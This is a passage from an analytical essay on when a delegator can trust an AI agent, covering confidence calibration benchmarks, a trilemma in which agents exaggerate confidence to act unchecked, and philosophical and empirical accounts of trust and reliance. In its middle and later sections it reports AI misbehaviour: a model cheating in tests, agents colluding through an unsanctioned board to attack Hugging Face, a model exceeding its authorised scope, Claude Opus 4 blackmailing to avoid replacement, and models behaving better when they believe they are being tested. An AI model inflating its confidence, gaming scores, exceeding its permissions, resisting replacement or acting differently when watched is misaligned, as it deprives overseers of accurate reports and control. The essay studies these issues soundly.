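Rabanser and colleagues find that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved on GAIA and has worsened in some of them. The table gives Princeton's τ-bench scores for seven models.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination |
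|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

An agent that always reported 100 per cent confidence would have a calibration score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash all have calibration scores within about 0.01 of their accuracy. Their Brier-based scores are also close to their accuracy, as they would be if the models almost always reported near-certainty. The rise in calibration from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash could therefore be due to higher accuracy alone, without any improvement in the model's ability to predict when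 it will be wrong.

The same may be true of OpenAI's models. If they were overconfident at every level, as Rabanser and colleagues' charts suggest for τ-bench, average stated confidence was about 0.875 for GPT-5.2 and 0.905 for GPT-5.5. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because accuracy rose. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that training has become better at reducing overconfidence, but these scores do not support that explanation.

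The GAIA benchmark provides better evidence that agents can be well calibrated. One agent solved 68.5 per cent of its tasks and scored 0.97 for calibration, far above what it would have scored by always claiming certainty. Rabanser and colleagues single out Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as well calibrated on GAIA, and they found its successor, Opus 4.7, consistently underconfident. Some developers seem able to produce models that do not overrate their own work.

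Discrimination is the more useful quality to an owner with good records, and the results for it are uneven. On GAIA it fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.76. On τ-bench it rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, but chance could explain the difference because GPT-5.5 failed only 16 attempts, spread over seven or eight tasks.

The agents rated their confidence only after they had finished. By then a τ-bench agent has already changed the airline's database, so a low rating could lead someone to repair the damage but could not prevent it. These tests also didn't measure how well the same agents could predict success before starting, when the owner could still give the request to someone else.

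Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because they consider it the only method available to ordinary users of the leading models. The alternatives they list require access to a model's internal workings, a second model to judge the work, or labelled results to train a predictor. But an owner who records her agent's mistakes has labelled results, and she can find simple patterns in them without a predictor. She can also compare repeated runs. Pan and colleagues include a similar test in their definition of reliable reasoning, which requires that independent runs not contradict one another when the system reports certainty.

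### Whether enough competence makes reliability redundant

An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, and it would be right to express complete confidence every time. One could therefore argue that developers should make agents more capable instead of measuring reliability separately.

Rabanser and colleagues answer this objection in an appendix. They accept that it is correct for a perfect agent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tests as agents improve. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. When an agent fails on the same identifiable tasks each time, its developers can debug those failures and its users can avoid those tasks. Neither remedy works if the agent fails on different tasks in each run. An accurate agent may also do much worse when the wording of a task changes.

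Two agents in the tracker have almost the same accuracy averaged over both sets of tasks, at 50.3 and 49.9 per cent. The slightly more accurate agent scores 0.55 for outcome consistency and 0.96 for robustness to rewording, while the other scores 0.67 and 0.87. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would miss these differences.

The more a failure costs, the closer to perfect an agent must be before the objection succeeds. At a success rate of 0.99, foreseeing every failure is worth only 0.4 per request to the shop owner, so the objection is fairly strong. If an unnoticed failure cost her 400 instead of 40, she would have to check every decision, and the same foresight would be worth 3 per request, which makes the objection weak.

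More broadly, the paper claims that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability gains comes from how reliability is scored. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and even the weakest agent averages 0.84 on it, so that third can hardly rise. The other components depend on accuracy, although the paper presents them as independent of it. For example, an agent that always claims certainty gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. The separate metrics are better evidence than the overall trend, and they show that a more accurate model can be worse at recognising its own failures.

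### The credibility trilemma

In the Princeton tests, the confidence an agent stated had no consequences. If the owner let the agent act alone whenever it claimed to be at least 92.5 per cent sure, an agent trained to value acting alone would have a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an agent cannot be fully helpful, calibrated and autonomous at once. A helpful agent chooses the action most useful for the task. A calibrated agent states its true chance of success in each case, which is stricter than matching confidence to results on average. An autonomous agent acts without asking for approval.

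In their model, the agent knows its true chance of success p and reports a confidence r. The owner has already committed herself to a rule that approves a report with probability q(r). When the accuracy of the report is measured by the Brier score, the agent's payoff is, apart from a term that its report cannot change:

−w_C(r − p)² + w_A q(r)R

Here R is the reward for doing the task, and w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and autonomy. Without the autonomy term, the agent does best by reporting r = p, but the term also rewards any report that makes approval more likely.

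Suppose R and w_C are 1, w_A is only 0.01, and the owner approves every report of 0.925 or more. If a request has a true chance of 0.85, the owner does not approve an honest report, so the agent gets 0. Reporting 0.925 instead loses the agent 0.075², or about 0.006, but gains it 0.01, so it exaggerates. It also exaggerates whenever the true chance is between 0.825 and 0.925. At the bottom of that range, the owner loses 4 per request by not checking the decision.

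Lovén and colleagues show that, under certain mathematical conditions, ordinary training methods that increase this payoff also push the agent's reports above the truth, so an agent can exaggerate without intending to deceive anyone. Small exaggerations are hard to detect, because halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it.

When approval depends on a fixed threshold, an agent can meet any two of the goals. A refund agent gives up autonomy if it makes the best decisions it can, states its confidence honestly and passes doubtful requests to staff. It gives up calibration if it makes the best decisions it can and exaggerates its confidence so that it can act alone. It gives up helpfulness if it is honest and acts alone by choosing only safe actions, such as offering every unhappy customer a standard voucher.

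The conflict disappears if the agent's true chance of success is above the threshold on every task, if it gains nothing from approval, or if approval does not depend on its report. Even when the conflict exists, it may be mild. Lovén and colleagues prove that the three goals cannot all be met exactly, but they describe the result as a trade-off, not a catastrophe. In the example, the owner could make better decisions by demanding a report of 1.00, though the agent's reports would be less honest. The agent would then exaggerate only when its true chance was above 0.90, and her greatest loss per request would fall from 4 to 1.

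Lovén and colleagues also tested their predictions in 540 configurations of an experiment based on "best of N", a method that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The results confirmed all five hypotheses, and they repeated the finding with two more model families. They acknowledge that their calculations exaggerated the largest effects. Such an experiment can show what such a reward favours, but not whether developers use one to train commercial agents. The overconfidence in the Princeton tests is not evidence that they do, because those agents had no approval to gain when they rated their work.

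Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, commitment and role separation, that preserve helpfulness and calibration but give up full autonomy. If the shop owner keeps good records, she has the simpler option of deciding what to check based on the kind of request and the agent's past results on that kind, and ignoring its stated confidence when granting approval. The agent then gains nothing by exaggerating, and she can still compare its statements with its results to learn whether they contain any useful warning. But if she starts acting on those warnings, she gives the agent a reason to stop providing them.

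## What competence and predictability leave out

A shop owner could know her refund agent's success rate and foresee most of its failures, yet still be wrong to depend on it next month, because she learned both from its conduct in conditions she has already seen. Most researchers on trust add another component to competence and predictability, such as the other party's motives, its purpose or its concern for the person who depends on it. They disagree about whether a delegator can learn anything from this component that she couldn't learn from enough evidence of conduct.

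### Competence, disposition and willingness

Castelfranchi and Falcone break trust down into beliefs about the agent. The delegator must believe that the agent can produce the result she wants (the competence belief) and that it will do what she needs (the disposition belief). If the agent has goals of its own, the disposition belief concerns its willingness, and they hold that willingness makes such an agent predictable. The delegator should also believe that the agent is confident in its own ability, since it is hard to trust someone who does not trust himself.

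Disposition is a narrower idea than predictability. A delegator may foresee exactly what a hostile agent will do, but she has a disposition belief only if she expects it to do what she needs. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable but not disposed to help. Competence and predictability are therefore enough to justify relying on an agent only when the delegator wants the conduct she foresees.

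Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula for trust multiplies opportunity, ability and willingness (intention times persistence). Suppose the refund agent has the order records it needs for 96 per cent of requests, can apply the rules correctly to 95 per cent, and uses that ability as the owner asked on 98 per cent. Each figure is above 92.5 per cent, the success rate at which the owner should stop checking. But their product is about 89 per cent (0.96 × 0.95 × 0.98), so she should check every decision.

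Multiplying the three factors is valid only if they are independent, which Castelfranchi and Falcone say they assume. The success rate is 0.89 if the three kinds of failure never occur on the same request, and 0.95 if they overlap as much as possible. They might well overlap, because a disputed order with missing records could also confuse the agent and make it more likely to approve the claim just to close the case. At 0.95 the owner should leave the agent unchecked, so the assumption of independence can change her decision.

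Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves note that someone who trusts an agent's abilities also trusts it to create opportunities and deal with outside problems, which weakens the assumption. If the refund agent could make up for half of the missing records by asking customers for a receipt, its success rate would rise from 0.89 to 0.91. Ability can also work against willingness, since a model can only cheat in tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's, if it is able to find a shortcut.

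The owner could fix the formula by estimating each factor given the ones before it. She would need to know how often the agent applies the rules correctly when it has the records, and how often it uses its ability as she asked when it has both the records and the skill to do otherwise. The product would then be exact, but the last factor is hard to estimate because she needs to have seen the agent in situations where it could have misused its skill.

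### Equal chances, different remedies

The three refund agents in the table each succeed 72 per cent of the time, and each has one weak factor.

| What goes wrong | Opportunity | Ability | Willingness | Chance of success | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order records are often missing | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.72 | Repair the database |
| The agent misunderstands the rules | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.72 | Rewrite the rules or use a better model |
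| The agent approves doubtful claims to close cases fast | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.72 | Stop rewarding speed, or limit what it can pay |

The owner gains 4.2 per request from any of these agents by checking its decisions. If she raises the weak factor to 0.98, the success rate becomes 0.94, and she gains about 7.1 by leaving the agent unchecked. If she instead perfects one of the factors already at 0.98, the success rate barely changes and she gains only 4.35. She cannot tell from the 0.72 success rate which factor to improve.

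Castelfranchi and Falcone add that the decision to delegate may depend on which factors make up the probability of success. One person might hand a nearly impossible task to a colleague he trusts completely, but refuse to hand an easy one to a colleague he doubts, although the chance of success is the same. They attribute this to differences in personality and rules of thumb. It can also be reasonable, because one kind of failure may do more harm than the other. Missing records cause errors more or less at random, whereas an agent that approves doubtful claims will attract more of them once dishonest customers notice.

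They also use the breakdown to explain which information is relevant. A father who wonders whether a boy can safely walk his daughter home asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing. He doesn't ask for a probability, and he has no interest in the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A theory that begins with the probability cannot explain why he asks those questions and not others.

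### Other lists of components

Mayer and colleagues argue that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, and illustrate this with an employee choosing a mentor. A skilled and honest mentor with no particular attachment to her might use what she confides about her mistakes to help the company at her expense. A kind mentor without ability might tell the wrong people about those mistakes and damage her career. They treat consistency as evidence of integrity but do not think it is enough, since a person can be consistently self-serving.

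Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), psychologists who studied couples, proposed three bases of trust: predictability, dependability and faith. Predictability concerns a partner's behaviour, dependability concerns the character behind it, and faith goes beyond what the evidence can establish. Bonnie Muir applied this list to people who supervise machines, while Lee and Neville Moray (1992) proposed performance, process and purpose as the bases of trust in automation. In couples, predictability was supposed to develop first and faith last, but Muir and Moray (1996) found the reverse among operators of a simulated plant. Lee and See explain that a new operator has seen little of the machine's performance but may have been told clearly what it is for.

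The philosopher Maria Banu, in *Whom Do We Trust?*, tries to reconcile the rival accounts by treating competence, predictability and responsiveness as all necessary. Competence includes judgement about how to apply a skill, so a colleague who has finished many projects may still lack competence if she cannot adapt her expertise to the current one. Predictability means being generally reliable and also having relevant reasons to do the particular thing. Responsiveness means attending to the needs of the person who is trusting. A friend who comes to help in the middle of the night is responsive even if she resents the call.

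| List | What the other party can do | What it can be expected to do | Why, or for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | Competence | Willingness, persistence | Part of willingness |
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Part of integrity | Benevolence, integrity |
| Rempel and colleagues | Not listed | Predictability, dependability | Faith |
| Lee and Moray | Performance | Performance, process | Purpose |
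| Banu | Competence | Predictability | Responsiveness |

The lists match only roughly. Competence is missing from the list for couples, probably because, as Banu observes, people take it for granted in personal relationships. The lists also combine their parts differently. When factors are multiplied, one near zero removes nearly all trust, however high the others are. Mayer and colleagues, by contrast, leave open whether an employee would trust a manager who favours her but treats others dishonestly. She has good reason to expect kindness from him, but may wonder when he will betray her too.

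Every list has an entry in the last column, but this is weaker support than it looks, because most of the lists began as descriptions of trust between people. People seem to have the same concern about machines. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) concludes that trust in AI concerns both morality and performance. That finding is about how people think, and it doesn't settle whether a delegator should care about an agent's motives at all.

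### The case for ignoring motives

A delegator wants a result, and the agent's motives affect that result only by affecting what the agent does. So once she knows how likely the agent is to take each action, knowing the motive behind it should not change her decision. The shop owner's thresholds illustrate this, since they include the agent's chance of success and the costs of each outcome, but not why the agent succeeds.

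Philosophers call these theories "risk-assessment views", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. On such a view, people are trustworthy if they are willing, for whatever reason, to do what others trust them to do, and trusting them means judging that relying on them carries little risk.

The encyclopedia describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he enjoys having them around to fantasise about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. The encyclopedia uses the case to object to the philosopher Russell Hardin's view that we trust people when we believe their own interests include ours. The case also counts against the idea that any motive is acceptable if the conduct is reliable. A defender of that idea can reply that the women have an interest in how their employer regards them, so his motive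 harms them directly and should be weighed with any other harm. That reply is fair, but it implies that between people a motive can matter apart from the conduct it produces. The shop owner has no comparable interest in how a refund agent regards her.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) gives a harder case. A weapons system might capably and reliably locate enemy vehicles and guide missiles into them without ever taking account of civilians nearby. We may therefore learn nothing about its moral characteristics from its ability and reliability. Testers could define success better by counting a strike that kills bystanders as a failure. The system's success rate would then fall, and nobody would need to ask about its motives. But testers can only count harms they have thought of. An agent that looked out for harms its designers had forgotten would be safer than one that did not, even if both had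 the same score.

### Where the record is silent

Knowing an agent's motives helps a delegator most when the agent has no relevant track record. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which started much of the modern debate, discusses a shopkeeper after someone has poisoned food on shop shelves. Customers may rely on him to take precautions because he wants to protect his profits, and also trust him to want them unharmed. As long as precautions pay for themselves, both motives lead him to take them. If precautions began to cost more than they earned, a shopkeeper who cared only about profit would drop them, and customers could not have told from years of safe food whether their shopkeeper was one.

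The same problem arises with work that nobody observes. Suppose the owner has audited all of her agent's past decisions and found 95 per cent of them right. Training may have led the agent to apply the rules, in which case it will be right just as often without an audit, or to satisfy the auditor, in which case it would be right only half the time without one. Both explanations fit the audited decisions equally well, so the record gives her no reason to change how likely she thinks each one is. If she gave the second explanation a 10 per cent chance at the start, she should still do so after 1,000 audited decisions. The chance that an unaudited decision is correct is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.905, and she should keep checking. She should do so even if she gave the second explanation only a 6 per cent chance.

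She could avoid this problem by auditing a random sample of decisions, provided the agent cannot tell which ones are in it. The sample would then be fair evidence about the rest. New situations and rare temptations are harder to check, because she cannot sample decisions the agent has not yet faced.

All of this is compatible with the risk-assessment view, at least for a delegator who cares only about results. The owner's 0.905 is still a prediction about conduct, and she considered the agent's aims only to make that prediction. But she needs beliefs about the agent's motives to decide how far its record applies, and a single success rate leaves them out.

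Knowing a motive may be a poor guide too. Banu points out that people usually act on a mixture of motives and reasons, and sometimes against their strongest feeling. I may keep a promise to someone I hate because it is right. Someone who wishes me well may let me down when another interest outweighs the wish. She also admits that we have limited access to other people's reasons and infer them from words, tone and past behaviour, often with bias. An owner who asks an AI agent about its aims has the same difficulty. An agent whose training rewarded pleasing answers would probably give the same reassuring reply as one that meant it.

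Good will also does not guarantee that an agent will respect its limits. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. Even if he meant well, he acted in an untrustworthy way, because he took charge of more than the parents entrusted to him. An agent asked to settle a refund would make the same mistake if it noticed that the shop's prices were too low and raised them. Willingness therefore has to include keeping to the task, and a delegator cannot infer from an agent's helpfulness that it will do so.

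### Three kinds of evidence from AI agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

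The incident shows that a record of agents working alone is weak evidence about what they will do once they can communicate. It also supports the view that aims matter. No one could have predicted whom the agents would attack from their skill alone, but anyone who knew they were pursuing a score had reason to worry about anything connected with the scorer. This is partly hindsight, since METR identified the aim only after the attack, and few people would have named Hugging Face as a target in advance.

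In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do in internal safety tests. OpenAI had begun releasing the earlier GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, but evidently did not rely on that model's record to judge its successor. Likewise, when an agent receives a new model, the delegator needs separate evidence that it stays within its limits, even if it is better at the task. The case is mildly encouraging because OpenAI found the problem before customers had the model.

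Evidence that models can recognise tests casts doubt on test records more generally. In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which a model working in a fictional company could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. This alone doesn't prove that recognising the test changed its behaviour, since something else in those runs could have affected both what it wrote and whether it blackmailed. But in the same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found causal evidence that models covertly break rules less often when they are aware of being tested.

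Such a model resembles the agent that satisfies the auditor. The delegator needs to know how it handles work it believes is real, but its clean test record is evidence about work it believes is a test. The model may not intend to deceive, since training could have taught it to behave more carefully in situations that look like tests. A model could also be less careful in tests because it believes the customers are fictional. In either case, the owner learns more from tests that look like her ordinary requests, and more still from a hidden sample of real ones.

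These cases show that an agent can perform well in tests and have a stable record while the delegator is still badly wrong about what it will do under new conditions. They do not refute the risk-assessment view, because each concerns conduct that someone failed to predict.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think that trust in an AI agent is impossible, however well it behaves. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on her good will, whereas we can rely on a person's habits, fear or greed. She writes that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Kant's neighbours are said to have relied on his regular walks to set their clocks. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they had depended only on his habits.

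A machine seems to fail this test. According to *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), a robot can disappoint its user by malfunctioning or by being less capable than he thought, but it cannot betray him, because betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. Joshua Hatherley, in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, draws on Baier and Hardin to argue that people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. The view that machines cannot be trusted still has defenders, including Pritchard (2026) in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*.

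The betrayal test is less secure than its wide use suggests. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* notes that most later writers have ignored Baier's words "or at least let down" and credited her with a test of betrayal alone. Zac Cogley complains that philosophers have used feelings of betrayal to detect trust without examining betrayal itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting him to misuse it, in the hope that their trust will make him more responsible. If he misuses it, they will probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed, yet many would say they trusted him.

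Other accounts of trust do not require good will. According to the encyclopedia, Richard Holton holds that we trust only those we treat as responsible for their actions, and Katherine Hawley holds that to trust someone is to believe that he has a commitment to do something and will do it, whatever his motive. Holton's account excludes today's machines unless people are right to hold them responsible. It is less clear whether Hawley's does. If the refund agent breaks a rule that its developer promised it would keep, the owner can reasonably feel let down by the developer. It would be odd to say that the agent had also made a commitment, unless a role or an instruction is enough to create one.

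Viehoff (2023), however, observes that people readily talk of trusting Google Maps to find the fastest route, or of not trusting a robot to vacuum the flat properly. Ordinary speech could be confused, but those who want to correct it have to show that it is. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) keeps the broad use of "trust" partly for this reason, while granting that talk of trustworthy AI may encourage people to think of it as human. *Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, usefully separates the objection that we cannot trust AI from the objection that we should not. A delegator who rejects the first may still accept the second for a particular agent.

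In *Trust does not need to be human*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) reply that Hatherley's conclusion follows only if trust has to be modelled on relations between people. On their account, to trust a medical AI is to rely on it with little monitoring or control. The owner only relies on her refund agent while she checks every decision, and trusts it once she stops checking. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust by a "contract", something specific the person expects the system to do. The trust is warranted if it results from the system's ability to keep that contract. The owner's trust could therefore be warranted for payment limits but not for disputed claims. The paper uses "trust" rather than "reliance" because people attribute intentions to AI, although it holds that AI has no real ones.

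The debate about autonomous software agents, often called the e-trust debate, is mainly about predictability. In *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, Durante (2010) says that one side treats predictability as an absolute value, so people can rely on such agents but not trust them. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, whom he discusses, point out that software can change itself many times during one slow exchange with a person, which undermines any trust built on past experience. They want agents to be "boringly predictable". Durante replies that full predictability would remove the uncertainty that trust requires, and that agents operating among other agents have to adapt. He instead wants people to be able to trace how an agent reached its decisions.

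He also answers the objection that machines feel neither remorse nor fear of punishment. A third party could record and publish an agent's failures, in place of a public admission. A sanction could reduce what the agent can do after each failure, until it could no longer act. These substitutes answer the practical part of the objection, because they would protect a delegator and give her better evidence. But they wouldn't make the agent sorry, so they won't persuade someone who thinks that trust requires a partner capable of remorse.

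Much of the dispute is about what "trust" means. Both sides can agree on how often the refund agent succeeds, what it will do when no one is watching and whether the owner should check it. If trust is a willingness to depend on an agent, based on beliefs about what it will do, then people can trust machines, and this doesn't imply that the machines care about them.

The choice of word can still have practical effects. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust, which concerns reliability and predictability in society. He warns that people regularly confuse the two, and that the companies controlling AI will exploit the confusion. An owner who thinks a friendly refund agent is loyal may stop looking for evidence of how it behaves when nobody is checking. If it then fails her, the only people she can hold responsible are those who built it, sold it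 or chose to use it, possibly including herself.

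## Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

A delegator's beliefs about an agent can be accurate or inaccurate, whether or not philosophers would say that she trusts it. Researchers call trust "appropriate" or "calibrated" when those beliefs are accurate, although *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. Calibrated trust doesn't guarantee good reliance, because the delegator still has to decide which of the agent's results to accept.

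### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the fit by three properties. Calibration is the match between a person's trust in an agent and the agent's capability. If the refund agent decides 85 per cent of requests correctly and the owner believes that it does, her trust is calibrated. If she believes 95 per cent, she overtrusts it, and if she believes 60 per cent, she distrusts it. (An agent's stated confidence can also be calibrated, but that concerns the agent's forecasts, not the owner's beliefs.)

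Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Suppose the owner tries three agents with success rates of 65, 80 and 95 per cent, and believes each succeeds 80 per cent of the time. She is right on average, but her trust has no resolution. She has no reason to prefer the best agent, which could earn her 7.5 per request, to the worst, which could earn her 3.5. Even if she chose the best one, she would check its work unnecessarily.

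Trust is specific if it applies to a particular part of the agent's work or a particular occasion. An owner's trust has high functional specificity if they expect the agent to do well on undisputed home-currency requests but badly on disputed foreign-currency ones. An owner who knows only the agent's overall success rate lacks this specificity and would leave the disputed requests unchecked.

Trust has temporal specificity if it changes as a system's reliability changes over time. If the order database stops updating one Saturday, an owner with such trust stops relying on the agent until the database works again. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* did not have such trust, since they trusted the GPS as much as ever after it lost its signal.

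A strong inclination to trust automation does not necessarily mean that a person's trust is poorly matched to what it can do. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) with automation of constant reliability. People who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a machine's abilities, but say this needs more research.

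### Why reliance should not match the success rate

According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke (1994) defined trust calibration as the relation between a user's reliance and a system's reliability. It is usually a mistake for people to match how often they rely on an agent to how often it is right, though this definition might suggest doing so.

Suppose an agent is right on 80 of 100 tasks, and the delegator knows this but cannot tell which 80. If she accepts its answers on 80 tasks chosen at random, she can expect these results.

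| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Rejected | 16 | 4 | 20 |

Her trust is perfectly calibrated and her reliance is proportional to it, yet she accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. If she does the rejected tasks herself and gets 60 per cent of them right, she ends up with 76 right answers (64 + 12), fewer than the 80 she would have had by accepting everything. If she gets 90 per cent right, she ends up with 82, fewer than the 90 she would have had by doing every task herself.

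A person who cannot tell cases apart should treat them all the same way. Let A be the average value of accepting an answer and B the average value of rejecting it. If she accepts a share s at random, the average value is sA + (1 − s)B. She should therefore accept everything if A is larger and nothing if B is larger. If A and B are equal, any share is equally good. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the same rule for random errors, which is to always follow the AI if it does better than the person on average and never if it does worse.

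The rule also applies to checking. At a success rate of 0.80, the shop owner earns 5 per request by checking every decision, but only 1 if she checks a random 20 in 100 and leaves the rest alone. The break-even probabilities tell her which policy to adopt for all the requests, not what share of them to check. (Random checks can still be useful as a source of evidence.)

A delegator who can tell an agent's right answers from its wrong ones should treat them differently. If 80 of 100 answers are right and she recognises them, she would accept 80 per cent of the agent's work and no wrong answers. Another delegator could accept the same share but include some wrong answers, so two people can rely on the same agent equally often with very different results.

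*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* concludes that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. This claim is too strong, since someone can reasonably rely on a model that is right 99 per cent of the time without knowing any of those patterns.

### Being right by luck

Suppose the owner sees that her agent's control panel looks expensive and concludes that the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time, which happens to be true. Her trust is calibrated, and she makes the best choice by leaving the agent unchecked, but she is right only by luck.

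*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* would call trust based on an agent's interface unwarranted, because the agent's trustworthiness did not cause it. The test is whether changing the agent's ability to do what is expected of it would change the trust. Good interfaces and good models often occur together because a large budget pays for both. But if the developer made the model worse and kept the interface, someone who judged by the interface would trust the agent as much as before. The paper proposes an experiment in which researchers would measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The amount of change would indicate how much of the trust was warranted.

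The lucky owner loses nothing as long as the agent stays the same. If an update lowers its success rate to 0.85, the control panel looks the same, so she keeps leaving the agent unchecked and loses 3 per request. An owner who had formed the same belief by auditing a sample of decisions every week would eventually notice the change and start checking. Warranted trust is valuable mainly because it can adjust when the agent changes, or when the owner considers another agent with an equally impressive control panel.

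However, the causal test can count reasonable trust as unwarranted. For example, if large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, an expensive control panel is weak evidence of a good model. An owner with no other evidence could reasonably trust the model a little more because of the panel.

Trust can also be warranted but inaccurate. Suppose an owner reads every audit but always adds ten percentage points to the result. Her trust is warranted because it rises and falls with the agent's ability, but when the agent's true success rate is 0.85, she believes it is 0.95 and wrongly stops checking. The paper notes that some writers call warranted trust "calibrated", but warrant and accuracy are distinct. A delegator needs both, because accuracy gives her a good decision now and warrant makes her next decision more likely to be good.

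### Two ratios for reliance

If a clerk and an agent both think that a shop should pay a refund, and the clerk pays it, we can't tell whether he relied on the agent or merely agreed with it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide alone, show them the AI's advice and let them decide again. They count only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ. When there are two possible answers, either the first decision or the advice must be right, and the person can either keep that decision or switch, which gives four outcomes. The table uses the names for these outcomes from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

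| First decision | AI's advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person follows the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the outcomes in two ratios:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases of correct AI reliance ÷ all cases where the first decision was wrong and the advice was right

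Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases of correct self-reliance ÷ all cases where the first decision was right and the advice was wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a high score on one means little without the other. Someone who always followed the advice would score 1 for RAIR and 0 for RSR. Someone who followed it at random 30 per cent of the time would score about 0.3 and 0.7. The two ratios add up to about 1 for anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, so a sum well above 1 is evidence that a person can tell the difference.

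The ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, as one would expect if the explanations simply made people follow the advice more often.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure with 200 participants, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI classified 86 per cent of such reviews correctly, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on only half of them. One group saw only the AI's advice, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Subtracting RSR from 100 per cent gives the rate at which people followed wrong advice, which can be compared directly with RAIR.

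| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points |
| Advice with highlighting | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 points |

The first group had a high RSR of 71.9 per cent, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But these participants rejected right advice almost as often, in 70.4 per cent of cases. They seem to have mostly kept their own opinions whether the advice was right or wrong. The highlighting may have helped the second group tell right advice from wrong, but each ratio has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference between the groups.

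The researchers say that people show appropriate reliance only if they do better with the AI than either they or the AI would do alone. Neither group met this standard. It would be the wrong standard for an AI whose errors nobody can detect. Schemmer and colleagues cite an example from Wang and colleagues (2008) in which a machine is right 99 per cent of the time and a person 50 per cent. The person should always follow the machine, but the pair would then do only as well as the machine alone. Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only tasks where many of the errors have a pattern.

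*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers had still not agreed on how to measure reliance. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so their findings may not apply to an owner who has worked with her agent for a year.

### Comparison with a rational decision-maker

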